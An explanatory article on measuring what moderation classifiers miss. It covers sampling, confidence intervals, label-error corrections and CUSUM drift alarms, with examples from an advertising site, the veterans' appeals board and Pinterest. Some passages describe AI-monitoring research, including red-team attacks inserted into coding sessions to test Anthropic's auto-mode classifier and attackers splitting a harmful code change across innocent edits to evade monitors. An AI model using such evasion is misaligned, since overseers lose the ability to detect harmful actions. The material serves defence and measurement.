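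Declining attention is the weakest of the five reasons to prefer aggregate monitoring, because aggregate monitoring also relies on people to label items, and they lose concentration too. Still, it reduces the number of errors that case-by-case review finds. If the site's reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the missed perfume ads they saw, they would find two in a year's sample instead of 16. The site can measure its reviewers' attention by adding ads with known answers to their queue, much as Anthropic did with the dangerous commands.

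### Corrected cases and an unchanged process

When a reviewer removes a perfume ad that the classifier wrongly passed, the classifier stays the same and will pass the next one. Human decision-makers could at least learn from being corrected, so if case review fails to improve even their decisions, it is unlikely to improve those of a classifier that nobody retrains.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who dispute a ruling on their benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board had a team of lawyers check a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

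Because the selection was random, researchers could treat the programme as an experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the courts or how often they won those appeals.

The researchers attribute this to the reviews having two conflicting purposes. The reviews were supposed to correct errors, but they also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, so every error the team recorded made the Board look worse. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), the Board reported 91% to 95% accuracy for more than a decade and counted errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had considered free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters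 of them. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with the appearance of accuracy. David Ames once headed the reviewing office.

The experiment shows that the reviews did not help even the cases that the team checked. It cannot show whether judges learned from the team's letters, because a judge who had learned would have written better decisions in both checked and unchecked cases, and the two groups would still have looked alike.

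Other evidence suggests that they learned little. According to Ho and colleagues' 2021 report, the US Social Security Administration had found by the early 2000s that its judges' decisions kept being sent back for largely the same reasons, and that the judges had not changed their behaviour much.

The Board's own errors also persisted. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified to Congress for GAO that reviewers recorded 608 errors in the Board's newer type of appeal over fiscal years 2020 to 2022. Three of the four most common kinds stayed the same throughout. The most common, at 31% of the total, was sending a case back to the benefits office unnecessarily. Officials had some ideas about the cause but had not formally studied it. Another kind, deciding questions outside the Board's jurisdiction, fell from about 20% of errors to 4% in 2022, and officials did not know why.

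The Board therefore had a random sample and a count of each kind of error, which is more than case review alone would provide. But it had not fully analysed the causes. Its reviewers also recorded only errors they considered "undebatable", so a judge who leaned the same way in every arguable case would not have shown up in the figures. The judges were free to ignore the feedback, and the Board did not check whether they had corrected their drafts.

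Curda also reports that the court sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, often because it found the Board's explanation inadequate. The Board replied that most of these cases go back by agreement between the two sides, without a judge's ruling, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions outright among 7,000 to 9,000 appeals a year. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the Board reaches the wrong outcome. It also isn't representative of all the Board's decisions, because veterans choose which ones to appeal and more than 92% are never appealed.

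GAO recommended that the Board investigate the causes of its common errors and study whether its judges decide similar cases alike. The Social Security Administration had already studied consistency between judges using "heat maps", charts that showed whether one judge or many were making a given error. The Board objected that judges must be independent and that variation between them is legitimate. After the testimony, the Board discussed the heat maps with the Social Security Administration, but GAO's online summary, *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), lists all four of GAO's recommendations as open. A classifier has no judicial independence to protect, so the Board's objection does not apply to the advertising site.

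Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is an example of correcting a classifier's process rather than individual cases. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past auto mode's classifier. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public or private, instead of blocking those particular attacks.

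Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to these attacks, the improvement suggests that the change addressed the cause of some errors.

### When a single item contains no evidence

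A careful reviewer with unlimited time could overcome most of these difficulties. But if each violating item looks exactly like a harmless one, a reviewer who judges items one at a time can do no better than chance.

Xu states the limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the violating items that a reviewer blocks and the harmless items that she approves. Guessing gives 50%. For any person or program that judges one item at a time,

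balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance between harmless and violating items. It is the largest difference, over all possible groups of items, between the probability that a harmless item falls into the group and the probability that a violating item does. The limit rises from 50% when both kinds of item have the same distribution (TV = 0) to 100% when they never look alike (TV = 1).

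To prove the limit, let A be the group of items that the reviewer approves. She approves a harmless item with probability P₀(A) and blocks a violating one with probability 1 − P₁(A). The average of the two is ½ + ½ × (P₀(A) − P₁(A)). TV is the largest that the difference in brackets can be for any group, so the average is at most ½ + ½ × TV. Xu acknowledges that this limit is a classical result. The paper's contribution is mainly to measure how close language models come to it.

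For this, Xu used the corrected version of the test with customers' data. Each type of detail now had four equally plausible values. A random draw picked two, and a coin toss decided which belonged to the user, so TV was exactly 0. All nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible score.

Xu then made the leaks obvious by taking the stranger's value from a different type of detail, so that a blood group might appear as a delivery address. TV was now 1, and a 20-line program found every leak, but the nine models averaged only 60.9%. Adding a sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. The nine included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the best models of 2026, so newer models may do better on the obvious leaks, though they cannot do better on the hidden ones.

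The models did much better on hidden leaks when they had a second answer to compare with the first. Xu ran the same request again with a different stranger's data in the system, so that a changed answer revealed a leak. The models reached 90.0% with both answers and an explicit rule for comparing them, and 65.8% with both answers but no rule. They stayed at 50.4% when they had to imagine the second answer.

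Xu's results compare two runs of one request, so they do not show that monitoring many decisions would work. But the formula also applies to groups of items. Suppose every watch on the advertising site has a serial number between 1 and 10,000. Genuine watches have random numbers, while a counterfeiter picks one number at random and stamps it on all his watches. A reviewer cannot tell from the serial number in a single ad whether the watch is genuine, because every number is equally likely in either case. But two genuine watches share a number only once in 10,000 pairs, while two of the counterfeiter's always do, so for pairs of ads from the same seller, TV is 0.9999 and the limit on balanced accuracy rises to 99.995%.

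Looking at many items together helps only if the violating ones are related in a way that harmless ones are not. If the counterfeiter gave each watch a new random serial number, checking the numbers in a million ads would be no more informative than checking one. Boundary exploitation tends to create such relations because people repeat what works. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which attackers spread a harmful change to a program over several innocent-looking edits. Combining a monitor that tracked the links between edits with other monitors reduced the share of undetected attacks from 93% to 47%.

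### Judging posts or judging the system

Legal scholars disagree about how much weight regulators of social media should give to individual decisions. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators and academics picture moderation as a kind of court, where moderators apply rules to one post after another. Regulators and academics therefore try to hold platforms accountable by giving users ever more rights to have individual decisions reviewed. Douek calls this "accountability theatre", because the scale and speed of online speech make moderation more than a collection of separate judgements. Douek argues that platforms make the most important choices earlier, when they design their systems, and that regulators should supervise those choices continuously.

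In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) replies that scholars do not hold the simple view Douek attributes to them. Douek cites only eight works for it, including one of Klonick's, and Klonick finds the view in none of them. Scholars have described moderation as a complex system for two decades. Klonick also argues that individual decisions are parts of that system, so nobody can understand the whole without studying them. Presenting the two approaches as alternatives could endanger the transparency and procedural protections users have gained. Klonick is also wary of Douek's proposal for a new government agency to set standards for the least visible parts of moderation.

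Who first described moderation as a system doesn't matter for finding systematic errors. Douek and Klonick disagree less about practice than the tone of their exchange suggests. In a sentence that Klonick quotes, Douek wants the available tools "expanded beyond individual error correction", which leaves room for appeals. Klonick defends appeals as a protection for users, and they can protect users even if they reveal few patterns.

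The example of the Board of Veterans' Appeals supports Douek's doubts about relying on reviewing individual cases. But Klonick is also right to be concerned about individuals. The advertising site could meet a target of 90% precision every month while removing the same honest dealer's ads every time.

### What case review does better

Only someone who reviews the dealer's case can restore his ads. Better overall figures don't help him, and he may have lost his customers before the site corrects the systematic error behind the removals, if it ever does.

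A reviewer can also find out what somebody intended. In the auto mode errors that Anthropic examined, the question was often whether the user had agreed to an action, which depended on what was said earlier in the session. On the advertising site, an ad that names a luxury brand and contains the word "fake" might come from a counterfeiter or from a collector selling a book about forgeries. The reviewer can read the rest of the ad, look at the seller's other ads, or ask for a receipt. Somebody would have to gather this information for each ad before it could be used in a count.

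A miss rate also doesn't reflect severity, because it counts every miss as one error. When Anthropic graded real sessions for harm, its scale ran from 0, for something like overwriting a temporary file, to 10, for something like leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a live database counted as 7. The site could weight its errors by severity, but somebody would first have to judge how severe each one was.

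A single serious event may not show up in the aggregate. If the advertising site's classifier misses 2,000 violating ads a day, missing one more that offers counterfeit heart medicine raises the total by 0.05%, far less than the daily variation. A pharmacist who reports the ad can get it removed within the hour. For the same reason, Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its experiment with the testers. People may also be more careful when a decision is larger and comes up less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of those rejections surely reflect a preference for a different plan rather than a danger the user spotted.

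Reviewers are sometimes the first to suspect a pattern, because they see details that were never recorded. A reviewer who has just removed her second "inspired by" perfume in a month may remember the first. If she can tell a colleague who has access to the year's labels, he can count how many there were.

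## Measuring what the classifier misses with a random sample

The reviewer's colleague can count only the ads that somebody has labelled. To learn how many counterfeits of any kind the classifier misses, the site has to label a random sample of the ads that nobody flagged or reported.

Suppose the advertising site has retrained its classifier. On Monday the classifier again flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 ads, and an audit of the flagged ads indicates that 8,000 are counterfeit offers. The site's staff want to know how many counterfeit offers are among the 990,000 ads the classifier passed.

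### Drawing and labelling the sample

The site first has to define the population, here every ad that sellers posted on Monday and the classifier passed. If it waits until Wednesday and samples only the ads still online, it misses any that sellers have deleted, such as those of a counterfeiter who sells out within hours and removes his ads. The site should therefore keep a copy of each ad and draw the sample from its log.

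It also has to choose whether to sample ads or views. Sampling ads gives every ad the same chance of being picked, while sampling views gives an ad with 1,000 views a thousand times the chance of an ad with one. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

A program then picks 3,000 of the passed ads at random. Random selection is better than taking the first 3,000 of the day, because people who post shortly after midnight may not sell the same things as everyone else. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for AI agents. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a random 5% of the activity that the system's first classifiers pass goes to closer review, because OpenAI is still testing whether those classifiers catch unknown kinds of misbehaviour.

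Finally, people label the 3,000 ads according to the site's policy. They should see everything a buyer would see, including the photographs, but not the classifier's decision. A labeller who knows that the classifier passed an ad may be more inclined to pass it too. The site can keep the decision hidden by mixing in some flagged ads.

### The estimate and its interval

Suppose the labellers find three counterfeits among the 3,000 ads. Then

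estimated misses = 990,000 × 3 ÷ 3,000 = 990

share of violations caught = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 990) ≈ 89%

Another random sample of 3,000 ads might have contained one counterfeit, or six, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives −130 to 2,110 misses. A negative number of misses is impossible, and the upper end is too low, because the formula relies on a symmetrical spread that such small counts don't have.

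An exact interval avoids this. If the classifier had missed about 200 ads, a sample of 3,000 would contain three or more of them 2.5% of the time. If it had missed about 2,900, the sample would contain three or fewer 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 200 to 2,900 misses, which puts the share caught between 73% and 97.5%.

The 8,000 is also an estimate, but nearly all the uncertainty in the share caught comes from the three ads. If the site audited 500 flagged ads and found 400 counterfeits, the true number among the 10,000 would probably lie between 7,650 and 8,350. With 990 misses, the share caught would then be between 88.5% and 89.4%.

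Labelling more ads narrows the interval. The table assumes that the labellers keep finding one counterfeit per 1,000 passed ads and spend a minute on each ad.

| Passed ads labelled | Counterfeits found | Eight-hour reviewer days | Misses (95% interval) | Share caught (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 6 | 200 to 2,900 | 73% to 97.5% |
| 12,000 | 12 | 25 | 510 to 1,730 | 82% to 94% |
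| 30,000 | 30 | 63 | 670 to 1,410 | 85% to 92% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 208 | 810 to 1,200 | 87% to 91% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. Estimating a rate to within a given percentage of its value also takes more labels when violations are rarer. Wei and colleagues calculated that estimating a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% probability, takes about 1,500 random labels at a rate of 5.9%, 9,500 at 1%, and 96,000 at 0.1%, the rate on the advertising site.

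The site could spread the labelling over ten days, at 3,000 ads a day, and pool the results. This gives the precision of the 30,000 row, but only for the average over those days, so a sudden rise in misses would be harder to see.

### When the sample contains no violations

Many kinds of violation occur in fewer than one item in a thousand. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe how their employer, Facebook, measured violations among the items its models had left up. For some policies, only one item in 10,000 or even 100,000 violated the rules. Facebook could label roughly 1,000 items a day for each of several hundred policy groups, so on many days the labellers found no violations of these policies.

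The classifier may have missed harmful items even if the sample contains none. If the advertising site's 3,000 sampled ads had contained no counterfeits, the classifier could still have missed up to about 1,200 that day, at 97.5% confidence. Bootstrapping, a common way to compute intervals, fails here. It draws many new samples from the labelled items and measures how much the estimate varies. If all the labelled items are harmless, those in every new sample are too, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

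Torabi and colleagues instead divided the items by score into K buckets, usually five to ten, and assumed that each bucket already contained a fraction of a violation. With K = 5, a bucket starts with 0.2 violating and 0.2 harmless items. If labellers then judge 600 items from it and find no violation, its estimated rate is

(0 + 0.2) ÷ (600 + 0.4) ≈ 0.033%

The overall estimate weights each bucket by its share of all items. Facebook then reported an upper bound, with a 97.5% probability that the true rate is no higher. Torabi and colleagues say that these bounds held more reliably than bootstrapped ones, in simulations and in nearly a year of use. However, the 0.2 is a convention, and it matters most for the rarest violations, because few real ones are found to outweigh it.

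For rare violations, Facebook gave regulators this upper bound rather than the estimate. An upper bound also falls when a company labels more items. Finding no violations in 1,000 random items gives a bound of 0.37%, while finding none in 30,000 gives 0.012%. Readers comparing these bounds across two years would need the sample sizes to tell whether violations had become rarer.

### Sampling more where violations are likelier

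Most of the 3,000 labels on the advertising site went to ads for sofas and bicycles that nobody would mistake for counterfeits. The classifier's scores can help to spend labels better. The site can divide the passed ads into strata, or groups by score, sample each one separately, and add up the results:

estimated misses = sum over strata of (ads in the stratum × counterfeits found ÷ ads labelled)

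Suppose the 990 missed counterfeits have the following scores, although the site doesn't know this yet.

| Score | Passed ads | Counterfeits | Ads labelled | Counterfeits expected in the sample | Misses each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 900,000 | 90 | 1,740 | 0.2 | 517 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 80,000 | 200 | 770 | 1.9 | 104 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 10,000 | 700 | 490 | 34 | 20 |

The site still labels 3,000 ads, but the standard error falls from about 570 misses to about 280. A plain random sample would need 12,000 labels for the same precision. The estimate also stays unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the samples the site could have drawn. A bad score makes the strata less useful and the estimate less precise, but it does not bias the estimate.

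The table allocates labels by a standard rule, in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of ads in the stratum and p is the share that are counterfeit. A stratum gets more labels if it is larger or if its ads are more evenly split between counterfeit and genuine. Since nobody knows p in advance, Wei and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample in every stratum. They also recommend strata with equal numbers of items.

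Wei and colleagues tested this on their ten-word filter for news-site comments, using a small language model to score the comments that the filter had let through. The best versions needed about half as many labels as a plain random sample, and the worst saved no labels. The advertising site in the table does better because of the favourable assumption that 71% of its misses are in 1% of its ads.

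They then estimated what share of personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities. They labelled 400 visible comments from each, in eight strata. In the politics community, 7% of these comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed 0.77% of all comments. Moderators therefore caught at most about 10% of the attacks, since some of the comments they removed may not have been attacks. In the legal advice community they caught at most 84%, but this figure is inflated because moderators there remove many comments merely for being off topic.

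The published intervals look too narrow. Wei and colleagues give an interval of 81% to 86% for legal advice, but it is based on six attacks in 400 comments. A plain random sample with that result would give about 70% to 93%, and by their own figures stratifying narrows the interval by only about a fifth. The difference between the two communities is still far too large to be due to chance.

Stratifying by score makes the estimate least precise for the misses that the classifier scores lowest. If the classifier systematically misses one kind of counterfeit, it gives those ads low scores, so they end up in the largest stratum, where the site labels only one ad in 517. In most weeks the sample would contain one or two of them, and each would add 517 to that day's estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but it varies a lot from day to day.

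### Giving every item its own probability

Instead of forming strata, a company can give each item its own chance of entering the sample. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest. They make the probability of drawing item j proportional to a weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views the item received that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect an item's chance of being sampled, and the small constant ε keeps that chance above zero even for the lowest-scoring items. Items without a score get a substitute such as the day's median, so new content is not left out. With both exponents at 0, every item has the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to be sampled.

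Such a sample contains far too many risky items. To undo this, Pinterest divides each item's contribution by the probability p of drawing it. The result is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, named after two statisticians who published the underlying method in 1943:

estimated prevalence = Σ (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ Σ (C ÷ p)

Y is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over the sampled items. The numerator estimates the views of violating items, and the denominator estimates all views.

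With Pinterest's exponents and a negligible ε, p is proportional to C × s. The views then cancel out, and each sampled item simply counts 1 ÷ s. Suppose a sample of 1,000 items consists of 400 with a score of 0.5, of which 80 violate the policy, and 600 with a score of 0.05, of which three do. In the sample, 8.3% of the items violate the policy. But an item with a score of 0.5 counts 2 and an item with a score of 0.05 counts 20, so the estimate is

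(80 × 2 + 3 × 20) ÷ (400 × 2 + 600 × 20) = 220 ÷ 12,800 ≈ 1.7%

Unequal weights have a cost, because a few heavy items can dominate the result. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted items that would carry about as much information. If a is the weight of an item in the estimate, here 1 ÷ s, then

effective sample size = (Σ a)² ÷ Σ a²

For the sample above, the effective sample size is 678 out of 1,000. This measure does not account for the sample containing more violations than a plain random sample would, so a smaller effective sample can still give a better estimate.

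Dobi and colleagues simulated the trade-off with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and 10,000 labels. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the interval 46% narrower. At γ = 2 it narrowed by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the labels. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a handful of low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

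Pinterest also tested the method with a deliberately worsened risk score, since the score might deteriorate when new kinds of violation appear. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average, but the intervals widened by 27% for a moderate deterioration and 63% for a severe one. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it is a poor indicator of this problem, and Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in each sample.

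The principle applies wherever rare events are hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses it to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. The method samples inputs that make the output much more likely, then reweights the results.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has run its system every day for more than a year. Each day it samples from all the items that people viewed that day, which can be tens of millions. A program reads the log once, without holding all of it in memory. For each item, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U) ÷ w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, so items with larger weights are more likely to be sampled.

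A language model labels the sampled items. It receives each item's images and text, along with a specialist-reviewed description of the policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence. Sample sizes differ between policies and are typically 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 items a day. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement and never removes anything because of them.

When people labeled the samples, Pinterest measured prevalence monthly or quarterly. Dobi and colleagues report that a label now costs about 5% of what it did then, and that results arrive about 15 times as fast. For three policies, weighting the sample by risk as well as views made the share of violations in it 6, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as weighting by views alone.

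The system also stores how each sampled item's views divide between countries, or between the home page and search, so one sample gives a prevalence estimate for each of these segments, with wider intervals for smaller segments. These estimates correlate only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, so Pinterest would have learned little about prevalence from reports alone.

After the initial test against specialists' labels, people continue to check a random sample of the model's labels. For two policies, Dobi and colleagues compared several language models with a single trained reviewer. A majority vote of three model labels scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below the reviewer on F1, which combines precision and recall. Individual models varied much more, with recall ranging from 14 points below the reviewer's to 8 points above. A company's measured prevalence could therefore change when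 it switches labelling models, even if nothing on the platform has changed.

Pinterest doesn't disclose the prevalence or its labelling model's error rates for each policy. Outsiders can check the statistics by repeating the published simulations, but they can't find out how much violating content users see or how much labelling errors distort Pinterest's figures.

### When the labels are wrong

For rare violations, that distortion can be large. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the labeller's recall, and f its false-positive rate. The labeller then reports

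measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose the advertising site uses a labelling model with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If it labelled all 990,000 passed ads, it would find 891 of the 990 counterfeits and wrongly add 989 harmless ads. The site would count 1,880 misses, nearly double the true number. The false positives inflate the count this much because there are about a thousand harmless ads for every missed counterfeit. Raising recall to 100% would make the count slightly worse, because it would add the other 99 counterfeits without removing any false positives.

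If the site knows r and f, it can solve the equation for the true prevalence. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its authors devised in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here it gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the site would have to estimate f, and small rates are hard to estimate. Suppose experts check 5,000 harmless ads and find that the model wrongly called five of them counterfeit. The interval for f then runs from 0.03% to 0.23%. The corrected prevalence is 0.18% at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end.

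Dobi and colleagues therefore spend most of their checking on harmless items. They normally report the uncorrected figure and apply the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They also draw the items for checking with the same probabilities as the main sample. If the labeller makes more mistakes on popular items, error rates from a readily available test set would be wrong for a measure that counts views.

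Another remedy is to have experts recheck every ad that the model calls counterfeit. In a sample of 30,000 passed ads, the model would label about 57 as counterfeit, including 30 harmless ones, and one expert could review them all in an hour. This removes almost all the false positives, but the count still excludes counterfeits that the model missed. Pinterest has experts recheck some positives when a figure rises unexpectedly.

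### A labeller with the same blind spot

Counterfeits that the labelling model overlooks cause the most trouble when the classifier overlooks them too. Suppose 900 of the 990 missed ads show the brand only in the photograph, and the labelling model, like classifier B, hardly uses photographs. It recognises the other 90 ads but only 45 of the 900. Even with no false positives, the site would conclude that its classifier misses 135 ads a day and catches 98% of counterfeits, when it actually misses 990 and catches 89%.

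A larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more trustworthy, because the interval is narrower but still far from the true number of misses. With 100,000 labels, the model would find about 14 counterfeits, which gives an interval of roughly 80 to 230 misses.

The Rogan–Gladen correction would work if the site knew that the model's recall on these ads was only 14%. The site would probably not learn this from a set of known counterfeits, because most of them would be ads the classifier had already caught, mainly those with the brand in the text. On such a set, recall might look close to 100%.

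Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that remove content, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Two models can learn the same shortcut from similar data, or apply the same badly written policy. The surest check is to have people label a random sample of ads that both the classifier and the labelling model passed. On the advertising site, 3,000 such ads would contain two or three of the 855 counterfeits that both models missed. The site therefore needs about as many human labels to find these shared errors as it needed for its original estimate.

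### Combining many model labels with few human ones

A company can still use a fallible labelling model without inheriting its blind spots. The model labels a large random sample, people label a small random part of it, and the company uses the human labels to correct the average:

estimate = average model label in the large sample + average of (human label − model label) in the small one

A label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, it doesn't need separate figures for recall and false positives, because it measures the model's net error directly on the items in question.

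Suppose the model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate labels 300,000 of the passed ads and calls 570 of them counterfeit, or 0.19%. People judge 3,000 of the same ads and disagree with the model on only three, all of which the model wrongly called counterfeit. The correction is −3 in 3,000, or −0.1%, which lowers the estimate from 0.19% to 0.09%, or about 890 misses a day.

The width of the interval depends mainly on how often people and the model disagree. Three disagreements in 3,000 ads leave about as much uncertainty as three counterfeits in 3,000 ads, so the site gains nothing from the 300,000 model labels. If the model's false-positive rate were 0.01%, disagreements would be about a fifth as common, and the 3,000 human labels combined with the model's labels would be as informative as about 14,000 human labels alone. For rare violations, the method helps only if the labelling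 model makes fewer errors than there are violations.

The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model has a blind spot. Human labelers would find some of the ads with the brand in the photograph, and the correction would raise the estimate. But the model contributes no information about those ads, so the interval would be nearly as wide as with human labels alone. The site can also multiply the model's labels by a factor between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. With a factor of 0, the model has no effect, and the site can choose a low factor if the model turns out to be poor.

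Dobi and colleagues mention a related technique for experiments on Pinterest. They use a labelled random sample to estimate how likely an item with a given score is to violate the policy, then apply those probabilities to a much larger number of unlabelled views. This makes small differences between two versions of a product easier to measure, but it relies on scores having the same relation to violations in both versions.

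### Reporting misses under the Digital Services Act

These methods could give regulators a figure that platforms don't currently have to produce. The Digital Services Act does not define "accuracy", so Wei and colleagues propose interpreting it as precision and recall, and estimating recall from a random sample of the content that moderation left up.

Their legal argument starts from the EU's AI Act, which also requires accuracy without defining it. According to the expert guidelines behind that law, accuracy may not be the most suitable measure for every application. Wei and colleagues connect the two kinds of error to fundamental rights. Wrongful removals, which lower precision, interfere with freedom of expression. When a platform leaves up illegal hate speech, which lowers recall, it fails to protect people from discrimination. Platforms also have a right to conduct their business, so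 the law should not demand more labels than necessary, which is why Wei and colleagues work so hard on stratified sampling.

A regulator would still have to decide whether recall covers illegal content or content that breaks the platform's own rules. Wei and colleagues consider the second easier to measure, because platforms have already turned their rules into instructions for reviewers, whereas somebody would first have to do the same for each country's criminal law. The regulator would also have to decide whether to measure recall on everything visible on the platform or only on what users have reported. Recall on reported content would take less work to estimate, but it would leave out the violations that nobody reports.

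Large platforms already publish recall figures. Trujillo and colleagues found a gap between YouTube's 0.15% and Facebook's 52%, but it probably reflects different definitions more than different moderation. To interpret either number, readers would need to know which content the platform sampled, how many unflagged items it labelled, how many violations it found, and who or what did the labelling.

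The number of labels needed for a proper estimate depends mostly on how rare the violations are. For the six Reddit communities, Wei and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 to 5,000 labels each would be enough to estimate the rate of remaining personal attacks to within 20%. At a minute per comment, 5,000 labels would take one reviewer about ten days. If one visible item in 1,000 contains a violation, labeling a plain random sample would take one reviewer about 200 days. The largest platforms, which have to report every six months, could easily do this for a few policies, but probably not for hundreds of them in every language they serve.

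## Tracking errors and scores over time

The estimate of 990 missed counterfeits covers a single Monday. A month later, sellers may have found a new gap, or an update to another system may have changed the classifier's inputs. The site can repeat the measurement every week, but the results will vary even if nothing has changed, so it needs a way to tell a real rise from random variation. It also needs some faster signals, because labelling takes days.

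### What to plot

The site can plot five series from its own records.

| Series | Needs labels | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated misses | Yes | More counterfeit ads at the same miss rate |
| Share of flags overturned | Yes | Easier appeals, stricter or laxer reviewers |
| Flag rate | No | A real change in the number of counterfeits |
| Score distribution | No | A harmless change in what people sell |
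| Share of ads with a valid score | No | Very little apart from a fault |

Only the first series, which comes from a weekly random sample of passed ads, measures missed counterfeits directly. If counterfeiters post twice as many ads, an unchanged classifier will miss twice as many, so the site should plot the share of counterfeits caught next to the number missed.

A flag is overturned when a reviewer later finds the ad harmless. The site could count successful appeals, but that count also rises when the site simplifies its appeal form. A random audit of flagged ads doesn't have this problem.

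The flag rate is available within minutes but is ambiguous. If it falls from 10,000 ads a day to 7,000, counterfeiters may have left the site, they may have found a way around the classifier, or the classifier may have stopped receiving photographs. The score distribution contains more detail because it also covers ads below the threshold. If hundreds of ads that used to score 0.2 now score 0.85, still below the threshold, the distribution changes but the flag rate stays the same.

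The share of ads with a valid score should be close to 100%. This is the easiest series to compute, but also the one most easily forgotten, because a classifier that never ran writes nothing to its own log.

### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the site labels a sample of 5,000 passed ads each week. If 0.1% of passed ads are counterfeit, the sample contains five of them on average. The site wants to find out quickly if that rate doubles.

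A common rule raises an alarm when a weekly count is more than three standard deviations above the average. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For an average of 5 a week, the limit is 5 + 3 × √5, or about 11.7, so a count of 12 or more would raise an alarm.

This rule doesn't account for earlier weeks. Counts of 9, 11 and 10 in successive weeks would all stay below the limit. Yet if the average were still five a week, the chance of 30 or more misses in any given three weeks would be only about 1 in 2,400.

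The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such excesses. Each week the site computes

S = max(0, previous S + count − 7.2)

and raises an alarm when S reaches 8. With six weekly counts, this gives:

| Week | Misses found | Count minus 7.2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
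| 5 | 11 | +3.8 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 10 | +2.8 | 8.4 |

The alarm comes in week six, although no count reached 12. S was last at zero in week three, so the rise probably began around week four, and the site can start looking there.

The 7.2 follows from the two averages that the site wants to tell apart. Under the Poisson distribution, a count of x is 2^x × e^(−5) times as likely with an average of ten as with an average of five. Because e^5 is about 2^7.2, this ratio equals 2^(x − 7.2). A count above 7.2 therefore favours the higher average, and one below 7.2 favours the lower. When S reaches 8, the counts since it was last at zero are about 2^8, or 256, times as likely under an average of ten. For other averages, the number to subtract is

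(higher average − lower average) ÷ ln(higher average ÷ lower average)

A CUSUM is less useful for changes much smaller than the one it was tuned to detect. If the average rose from 5 to 6.5, S would still tend to fall back to zero, and the alarm might take many months. The site could run a second CUSUM that subtracts a smaller number. The site also needs a fairly accurate figure for the normal average. If it assumes 5 when the true average is 7, it will get frequent alarms without any change.

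### Delay and false alarms

Lowering the alarm level gives the site earlier alarms but also more false ones. The table shows the averages for Poisson counts, with the delay measured from a sudden doubling of the misses.

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Weekly audits until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One count of 12 or more | 3.5 years | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | 3.5 years | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 8 | About 25 years | 3.7 |

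With an alarm level of 5, the CUSUM produces as many false alarms as the three-sigma rule but detects the doubling sooner. With an alarm level of 8, it detects the doubling slightly later than the rule but produces about a seventh as many false alarms.

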